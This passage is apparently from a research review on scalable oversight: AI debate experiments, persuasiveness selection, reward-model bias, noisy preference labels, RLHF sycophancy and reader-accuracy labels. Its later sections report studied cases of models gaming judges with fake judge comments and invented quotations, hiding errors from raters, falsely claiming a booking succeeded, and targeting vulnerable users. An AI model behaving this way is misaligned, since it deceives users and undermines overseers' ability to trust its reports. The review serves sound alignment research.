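In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as controlled nuclear fusion and mirror images of natural molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts. The judges had no story to search and no verified quotations, so they had to weigh the arguments using what they already knew.

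Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps by bad luck, in which case its accuracy would tend to rise on a second attempt anyway. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Average accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48% to 58%, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit.

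The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged debates in the main test and 80 judged consultancies. With groups of that size, chance could move the nine-point difference in final accuracy by about 15 points either way.

Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussions and 62.2% afterwards. When the researchers instead combined judges' separate verdicts in groups and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Developers may therefore get better results by collecting several independent verdicts than by asking raters to reach agreement.

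The gold labels are also weaker than those for the stories, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. One of the statements labeled true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The ban covered only flights over land, and Concorde continued to fly to New York, so a judge who knew this might reasonably have hesitated to call the statement true.

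The same debates helped language model judges less reliably than human judges. Without an assigned opinion, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with a model can't assume that debate will help the model as it helped people.

### Why the results differ

Of the experiments in the table, those by Bowman and colleagues had four options per question and the rest had two. Where a study measured accuracy before each method, the unaided column gives accuracy before consultancy, then accuracy before debate.

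| Study | Who argued | What else the judge could use | Unaided baseline | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, no replies | Professional writers | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | 68.0% with story, 73.3% with quotations too | – | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | Professional writers | Story for 5 minutes, quotations | 74.8% with story and quotations | – | 72.2% |
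| Bowman and colleagues, exams | Helpful chatbot | Nothing | 57.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | Helpful chatbot | Story for 5 minutes | 48.6% | 76.8% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
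| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 61.4%, 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 51.3%, 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate's gain in accuracy over the unaided baseline ranges from slightly below zero to more than 30 points. It is largest when the judge starts with no information and the experts can supply verified quotations. But most of that gain doesn't depend on having two experts. In the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues, a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time still raised accuracy from about 50% to 74%, because even a dishonest consultant had to quote some of the story.

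Debate's lead over consultancy is much steadier. It is about ten points with human experts, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, and nine points with Claude Opus 4.5. The exception is GPT-4, which defended wrong answers poorly, so a dishonest consultant had little advantage for an opponent to remove. The lead does not depend only on the story collection that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used, because it also appeared with COVID-19 claims and scientific topics.

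Verifiable evidence seems to help judges reach the right answer. Judges were right 78% to 88% of the time after debates with verified quotations, compared with 58% to 70% in the two experiments without them. Those two experiments also differed from the others in their subjects, their judges and the judges' prior beliefs, so the gap can't be attributed to quotations alone. No human study has run the same debates with and without verified quotations.

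Judges also respond to style even when a second model argues the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing how one side presented its case moved people's verdicts towards that side, whether or not it was right.

Whether debate is better than a single adviser also depends on how often the adviser would be wrong. Assuming judges' rates of agreement stayed the same when errors were rarer, judges advised by one of the human experts in Michael and colleagues' study would match the 84% accuracy of debate if that expert was right about 86% of the time. For the COVID-19 claims, the threshold would be about 70%. The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues fits this pattern. People did better with one explanation than with arguments for both sides, but if half of ChatGPT's verdicts had been wrong, they would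 have done slightly better with both sides (about 65% compared with 61%).

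## When does selecting arguments for approval raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Khan and colleagues showed their human judges the best of 16 drafts. They also tested different numbers of drafts with language model judges to see how accuracy changes as arguments get better at winning approval. More persuasive arguments made these judges more accurate when two debaters argued opposing sides, but less accurate when there was only a single consultant.

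This selection resembles RLHF on a small scale. One model writes drafts, another predicts approval for each, and the draft with the highest predicted approval is chosen. Unlike in RLHF, the model that writes the drafts doesn't change.

### Choosing a draft

A *preference model*, GPT-4-Turbo, made the predictions without having read the story. In a debate, it read each draft beside a stock reply from the other side: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." It then gave the probability that the expert's answer was correct, and the judge received the draft that produced the highest probability.

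One question was about a narrator's attitude to Gorb, a man who pretends to be an alien to get a job. The preference model gave one draft a probability of 99.98% and another 95.4%, so it selected the first. It never used the gold label, so it selected drafts the same way for experts defending wrong answers.

### Measuring persuasiveness without gold labels

A debater's *win rate* is how often the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each debater argues both sides of every question. If a debater wins 80% of the time with the right answers and 40% with the wrong ones, its average win rate is 60%, which makes it more persuasive than its opponent. You can calculate this average without knowing which answers were right.

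Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. Each debater played four matches of 291 questions against opponents of similar strength. The researchers then gave every debater an Elo rating, as in chess, choosing the ratings that best fitted the observed win rates:

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

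Only the differences between ratings matter, as with reward model scores. Claude 2.1 without selection had a rating of 0 by definition. GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts averaged a rating of 141 across three model judges, which predicts that it would beat Claude 2.1 without selection about 69% of the time.

The next table shows how often the debater with more drafts won when both debaters used the same model.

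| Debater | Drafts compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

Selection made debaters more persuasive, but choosing among more than about 16 drafts brought no further gain. The gains were largest when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. GPT-4-Turbo also selected the drafts, so part of the improvement probably came from choosing arguments that this particular model rates highly.

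### Opposite results for debaters and consultants

To measure accuracy, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The copies are equally persuasive, so each can expect to win half the time. The judge's accuracy depends on how much more persuasive the model is when it has the right answer. If E_C is its rating with right answers and E_I its rating with wrong ones, then

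judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

A 100-point advantage for the right answer gives 64% accuracy, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%. In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when defending right answers. All three model judges were also more accurate in the separate debates between copies of these stronger debaters.

With consultants, by contrast, as the number of drafts increased, those arguing for wrong answers gained more approval than those arguing for right ones, and accuracy fell. With the best of 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo as judge was right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies, compared with 48% without any arguments.

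Part of the fall in consultancy follows from arithmetic. Half of the consultants defend wrong answers, so a judge who approves of 90% of them must accept at least 80% of the wrong ones, and can be right at most 60% of the time. Whenever approval is above 50%, the limit is

highest possible accuracy = 150% − approval

In consultancy, unlike in debate, accuracy can only be 50% when approval is 100%. Khan and colleagues added this point to their data before drawing the trend line for consultancy, so the line slopes down partly because of a result they did not need to measure.

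*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If consultants were right half the time, 90% approval and 54% accuracy would mean that the judge accepted about 94% of right consultants and 86% of wrong ones. People were 78% accurate with the same kind of consultant, so with the same even split they approved of at most 72%. Selection might therefore lower people's accuracy less than it lowered the model's.

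The evidence for a rise in accuracy in debate is also weakened because the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than selection did, so much of the trend comes from comparing weaker models with stronger ones. Khan and colleagues also report the rise when they include only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters that differ in model and number of drafts. But Arnesen and colleagues consider the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

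### Why an opponent changes the result

A debater with the right answer can usually find better evidence in the story. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of this evidence by changing what experts could show a model judge. Accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy when experts could argue but not use verified quotations, and was highest when they could only quote. Free argument therefore made it easier to mislead the judge, while evidence helped experts who were defending the right answer. Stronger debaters also used more and longer genuine quotations.

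For consultancy, Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so the wrong arguments have more room to improve. Their debate data give this some support, because the preference model's predictions varied more among drafts for wrong answers than for right ones. Selection raises scores more when drafts vary more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 drafts averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a side with twice the spread gains twice as much.

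In a debate, a misleading draft may score well against the stock reply but still fail once the judge sees the opponent's evidence. A consultant has no opponent to show the judge evidence against a misleading draft.

Models may also argue better for the correct answer because they are more likely to believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. But this was true in both debate and consultancy, so it can't explain why selection had opposite effects in the two.

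Arnesen and colleagues tested how much debate benefits from each side exposing the other's errors. They gave a language model judge different combinations of arguments about stories it could not read.

| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
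| A debate | 77% |

Readers were nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant. Seven of those points came from seeing a case for both answers, even though the consultants who made the two cases had not seen each other's arguments. Readers were also as accurate with one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as with two-round debates.

Replies may matter more to people. Khan and colleagues examined human judges' mistakes in debates and found that the honest debater had failed to answer its opponent adequately in 26% of them, but poor choice of quotations was more common, at 67%.

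### What people judged

The curves come from language model judges, and there is much less evidence from people. Khan and colleagues' main human test used only the strongest version of each method. In earlier trials, they changed the prompts, the model and the amount of selection, including one trial with no selection. People's accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92% across these trials and the main test. Each trial used different questions and often changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the small range whether selection helped.

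The researchers also collected 519 human judgements of arguments by two weaker experts, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16. People were less accurate after these debates than after any debates between GPT-4 models. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants. These results agree with those from model judges, but the comparison is between different language models rather than different amounts of selection.

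Human judges had similar results with the two weaker debaters, although the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. The gap between the better of the two and GPT-4-Turbo was only 62 points. A rating based on model judges is therefore an imperfect measure of what persuades people.

### Training models to win

Selecting arguments leaves the model that writes them unchanged, whereas training can teach it new ways to persuade. Arnesen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using a variant of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards preferred outputs without a separate reinforcement learning step. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that made the judge more confident. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on the human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, but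 no people judged the new arguments.

The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four points. The consultant's approval rose from 36% to about 50%, but accuracy showed no clear trend. So the advantage of training with an opponent appeared again, but the fall in accuracy under consultancy did not. One likely reason is that this judge was less agreeable. At 50% approval, accuracy can be as high as 100%, so the rise in approval did not have to lower accuracy.

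Training increased the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches by 96% and reduced it in the consultant's by 70%, though the reduction was barely significant. Almost everything the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters that did better with the trained judge also tended to do better with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). Training therefore seems to have adapted the consultant more than the debater to the weaknesses of one judge.

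In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training on a weaker model's approval eventually lowered correctness. They also ran a debate version, in which the same model played both the solver and a critic who argued the solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With the critic, correctness peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without it. The judge also remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the critic. Without the critic, the model learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by late in training almost every solution contained them. These comments did not appear in the debate version.

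A critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing longer arguments, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less space to explain subtle errors. With a much weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed about mistakes. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and improved correctness.

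Kenton and colleagues describe two other attempts, which had mixed results. In a similar maths experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic raised accuracy, but that selecting the critic's most successful arguments added little.

### Tasks without a text to quote

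The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is less certain outside reading comprehension. Arnesen and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study, Kenton's team found a pattern on reading questions similar to the one Khan's team found, but could not reproduce it on other kinds of tasks.

Khan and colleagues had also tried debate on ten general tests of knowledge and reasoning, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate did worse than the best simpler method on nine of them. Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded or pointed out their own errors. Concessions make judging easy, so accuracy can look high even when the debater is poor at persuading. This is one reason the researchers chose prompts by win rate rather than accuracy.

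Programs and logic puzzles offer other kinds of evidence that a judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on these tasks. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by lowering the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The study did not select or train critics for persuasiveness, and all its judges were models.

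The more recent human experiments on COVID-19 claims and unfamiliar scientific topics did not select or train debaters for persuasiveness either. They show that people can benefit from debates about topics other than fiction, but not whether that benefit would grow or shrink as debaters became better at winning.

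## What do these studies show about labels based on approval?

Most of the experiments so far measure what people do with an output that a model has already written. A developer who trains on people's verdicts also needs to know how those verdicts will change the next outputs. The case against approval-based labels is an inference in three steps:

1. Raters approve of some wrong outputs.
2. The reward model learns what those outputs have in common and scores it highly.
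3. Training makes outputs of that kind more common.

Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that raters approve of wrong outputs requires comparing their verdicts with gold labels, which many of these experiments did. Showing what a reward model has learned requires pairs of outputs that differ in a single feature. Showing the effect of training requires measuring both correctness and people's verdicts before and after it. The RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues did this, but its truncated stories make it a poor guide to ordinary training.

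Even if all three steps hold, training on approval can still improve a model, because raters approve of right outputs too.

### Selecting outputs by approval

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and a developer keeps only the ones that raters approve of.

| Kind of answer | Written | Approval rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Plainly wrong | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Wrong but polished | 10 | 70% | 7 |
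| All | 100 | 59% | 59 |

Of the 59 answers kept, 40 are correct, so correctness rises from 50% to 68%. But polished answers made up 20% of the errors before selection (10 of 50) and make up 37% after it (7 of 19). If the model learns to write this new mix, and readers approve of each kind of answer as often as before, readers' accuracy rises only from 71% to 72%, because they see fewer wrong answers but accept a larger share of them.

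If the model can't find the right answer, perhaps because it doesn't have the document the question is about, correctness stays at 50%, but training can still make the errors more polished. The same increase in polished errors, from 20% to 37% of all errors, raises approval from 59% to 62% and lowers reader accuracy from 71% to 68%. If training continued until every error was polished, approval would reach 75% and accuracy would fall to 55%.

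In the table, polished errors win less approval than right answers, so repeating the selection would keep raising correctness. If raters instead approved of polished errors more often than right answers, at a rate of 90%, correctness would climb to 75% after three rounds of selection and then fall to 61% after ten. The maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a weaker model gave the verdicts, had a similar rise and fall.

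### Errors that more labels remove

Some labeller errors are random, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention. If each labeller has a 70% chance of preferring the right answer to a wrong one, the majority of five will be right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 will be right 98% of the time.

Other errors are systematic, meaning that many people make the same one, and collecting more labels can then make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. For example, if the wrong answer is so polished that each labeller has only a 40% chance of preferring the right one, a majority vote of five labellers will be right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 15% of the time.

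Random errors also do less harm to a reward model. If people prefer one output 80% of the time and a tenth of the labels flip by accident, the labels favor that output 74% of the time. The gap between the two outputs' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but the preferred output still scores higher.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the results. For the smaller of two reward models, swapping 10% of the labels at random reduced accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. Swapping 30% at random made this model reverse about 20% of its original preferences, while swapping the 30% of pairs that had been the closest calls made it reverse 40%.

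When half the labels were wrong, using a reward model trained on these labels to choose the best of 64 responses did no better than choosing at random, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. A developer could easily miss this damage, because the damaged model's own scores still rose as it chose from more responses.

### How stable are preference labels?

Wu also tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the page asking them to explain their choice presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure *choice blindness*.

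One participant chose a reply that attributed the name "morning star" to the brightness of Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

The result is weak evidence about the labels themselves, though Wu presents it as a challenge to the idea that people have stable preferences. The software recorded each choice before the switch, so no labels changed, and ordinary labelling doesn't involve switching replies. In 35% of cases, the explanation fitted the reply the participant had really chosen, and in 21% it fitted the switched one. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either. Some people may have remembered their choice without noticing or mentioning the switch.

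The study's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is a better indication of noise than the previous figure. If both sets of labellers made independent errors at the same rate, each would have chosen the generally preferred reply only about two-thirds of the time. Agreement may have been low because the replies in many pairs were close in quality.

A more direct test of stability is to have the same person rate the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeated ratings in two existing datasets. In one, a person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Across that dataset, the same person's scores for matching or nearly matching items differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time.

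The other dataset contained ratings of how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Because the less consistent raters leaned toward lower scores, collecting more labels would not cancel out their effect.

These judgements of harm had no gold label, so this doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Part of the link may come from the scale, because someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models.

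### What reward models learn from the labels

A reward model can amplify a slight preference in the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to increase one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They then compared the choices of reward models and other automated judges with those of people, who judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

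The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

The training labels partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn such a pattern and apply it where people wouldn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same problem with length, where RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers. It also warns that correcting for one feature can push training towards another, and that penalising length can remove useful information.

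These results support the claim that reward models learn surface features from labels. But people did not generally like the vague or jargon-filled answers in the experiment, so part of the problem comes from how reward models generalise rather than from people's approval. A long or vague answer can also be correct, so the results don't show that reward models learn to reward errors.

### Raters who see only part of the work

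Raters can make systematic errors simply because they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can use a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it.

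Suppose half of attempted installations succeed. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user won't know to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it failed and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped it, and so values the log at −0.6.

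| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Training on this rater's preferences would teach the assistant to hide errors unless the rater thought a silent log had more than a two-thirds chance of hiding a failure. Unlimited comparisons from the same rater would not help, because they would only measure the mistaken preference more precisely.

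Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call the average amount by which raters overrate a model's behaviour its *overestimation error*, and the average amount by which they underrate it its *underestimation error*. It follows that

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

When the behaviour that looks best to raters differs from the behaviour that is best, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Raters must therefore overrate it more than the other, underrate it less, or both.

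Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for when an assistant gains approval by making raters overestimate its work more, as with the hidden errors. They use *overjustification* for when it sacrifices real value to make raters underestimate its work less. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because a sceptical rater would otherwise assume it had skipped the work.

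For yes-or-no verdicts, the approval rate minus the correctness rate equals the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected. In the selection example with correctness fixed at 50%, this difference grows from 9 percentage points (19 − 10) to 12 (22 − 10).

The theorem gives the direction of the problem but not its size. It also assumes that raters choose between outputs according to how valuable they expect each to be. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows exactly what raters believe can sometimes correct the problem. In their small simulations, this worked in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. But a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the hiding command, so the developer can't learn from raters' choices how much they would object to its use.

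### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward score, and β is how strongly training pursues reward. This gives

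new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average e^(βr) of agreeing responses / average e^(βr) of correcting responses)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 40% with β at 1 and to 65% with β at 2. If correcting responses scored one point more instead, agreement would fall to 8% with β at 1. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to 3% with β at 1, so a model that already corrects the false belief with high probability has less sycophancy to amplify.

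Average scores can be a poor guide to the effect of strong training. Suppose all correcting responses score 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing responses have a lower average, 0.5, and weak training (β = 0.1) slightly reduces agreement. But strong training (β = 1) raises agreement from 20% to 59%, because it heavily favors the few responses that score 5.

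The score gap comes from labels that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. A reward model that fits people's choices perfectly gives agreeing responses higher scores on average when the average log-odds of preferring them is above zero. Corrections can score higher on average even if most raters prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing responses. They prefer the agreeing response by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons, but prefer the correction by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds is −0.11, so the reward model scores the correction above the average agreeing response.

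Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a user's unfounded objection to the answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

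The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that the difference in reward predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. It also means that truthful responses earned a higher reward on most of these prompts.

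Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. In the example with a one-point gap, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. But a developer has to know which beliefs are false to apply the penalty, and approval-based labels don't contain that information.

### Annotators and users

Developers get approval-based labels from trained annotators and ordinary users. Annotators judge outputs as part of their job and follow written guidelines. Users know what they wanted, but they rate only the replies they choose to and may not realize that their own question contains a mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that labels will be more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, but they have not tested this.

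In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of Meta's chatbot replies would get a heart from users. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers combined the model's score with rewards for helpfulness and safety trained on annotators' labels. In a live test, the chatbot version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them but scored lower on both helpfulness and safety rewards.

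Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. When Han and colleagues trained a model too strongly to earn hearts, it began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies. This is a clear case of a model learning what approved outputs have in common, although they don't report whether its answers became less accurate. Hearts were generally associated with more helpful but less safe replies, so the two kinds of label did not always conflict.

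A small group of users can shape a model's behaviour without changing its average ratings much. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

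In another task, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while responding normally to most others. More ratings from the other 98% would not necessarily prevent this, because the model can treat the two groups differently. Language models played all the users, so the study by Williams and colleagues does not show how many real people would give such ratings.

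OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows a similar risk in a real product. OpenAI believes that several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

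OpenAI's automated tests had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had specifically reported sycophancy, and the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users would then have more time to discover bad advice, but the company would still be measuring approval.

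### What approval gets right

Approval often favours better models. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared four sizes of Llama 2 on 160 standard test scores and on the preferences of more than 2,000 annotators. For most tests, people preferred the versions that scored higher.

But with only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The models also came from one family, so preferences and test scores may have agreed largely because bigger models were better at most things. People's preferences on open-ended factual questions were unrelated to most test scores, and their preferences on prompts designed to provoke dishonesty tended to correlate negatively with them. Schaeffer and colleagues show that approval can help rank models of very different ability, which is easier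 than telling a right answer from a convincing wrong one.

Better raters would help, especially if they caught polished errors. In the selection example, suppose expert raters approved of only 30% of polished errors, the same rate as for plain ones. Selection would then raise correctness from 50% to 73%, and polished answers would still make up 20% of the errors. Raters can therefore miss some errors without making the remaining ones more convincing, as long as they don't miss polished errors more often than plain ones.

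The evidence that experts with enough time and tools would achieve this is mostly indirect. More time helped people answer Khan and colleagues' reading questions, but the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong when they hurry. The unease of OpenAI's expert testers also supports the idea. But none of the experiments described here compared a model trained on careful experts' labels with one trained on ordinary raters' labels. Expertise also can't replace missing information, since an expert who sees only the installation log still has to guess what the assistant did.

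People also want things from a model besides accuracy. Someone who gives a heart to a comforting reply or prefers the funnier of two stories has not made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Gold labels for facts would not show a developer which of these qualities people want.

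A preference label records which reply a user chose, but not why. When a user prefers a warm, wrong reply to a curt, correct one, the developer receives the same label as when both replies are correct and the user prefers the warm one.

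## Can labels be based on what readers end up believing?

A preference label doesn't record whether the user has come to believe something false, but a test of the user's knowledge can. A developer could therefore label each output by how much it improves readers' answers to questions about its subject. The procedure for such a *reader-accuracy label* has five steps:

1. Choose questions that have gold labels.
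2. Ask readers the questions before they see any output.
3. Show each reader one output.
4. Ask the same questions again.
5. Reward the output by the average change in accuracy.

If n readers answer m questions each, the formula is

label = (right answers after reading − right answers before reading) / nm

The label is positive if the output changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and negative if it did the reverse. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the practical value of an explanation in nearly the same way, as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. Accuracy without the explanation can be measured in a separate group of readers, which avoids the problem that readers tested twice learn from the first test what to look for.

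In the earlier example of the shopper who needs 8K resolution, the assistant's selective reply mentions the good reviews and the price cut but not that the television has only 4K. A complete reply includes all three facts. The table gives made-up results for readers of each reply.

| Question | Right before reading | Right after the selective reply | Right after the complete reply |
|---|---|---|---|
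| Are the reviews good? | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Has the price fallen? | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Does it have 8K resolution? | 50% | 30% | 95% |
| Average | 50% | 73% | 92% |
| Label | | +23 points | +42 points |

Neither reply contains an error, but the complete one gets a much higher label because of the third question. Without that question, the selective reply would score +45 and the complete one +40, because readers of the longer reply remember each fact slightly less well. Training would then favour the reply that misleads the shopper.

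### Choosing questions and finding readers

The television example is easy because the developer knows which features matter. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case, in which one language model tries to interest another in a house with five known features. After each message, the researchers compared the buyer's beliefs about the features with the truth, so a seller could score lower for leaving a false belief uncorrected. Training a model to reduce these false beliefs cut deceptive behaviour by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. But a language model supplied the buyer's beliefs, and people judged only how deceptive the conversations were. A question about a medical treatment may also have no complete list of facts to test.

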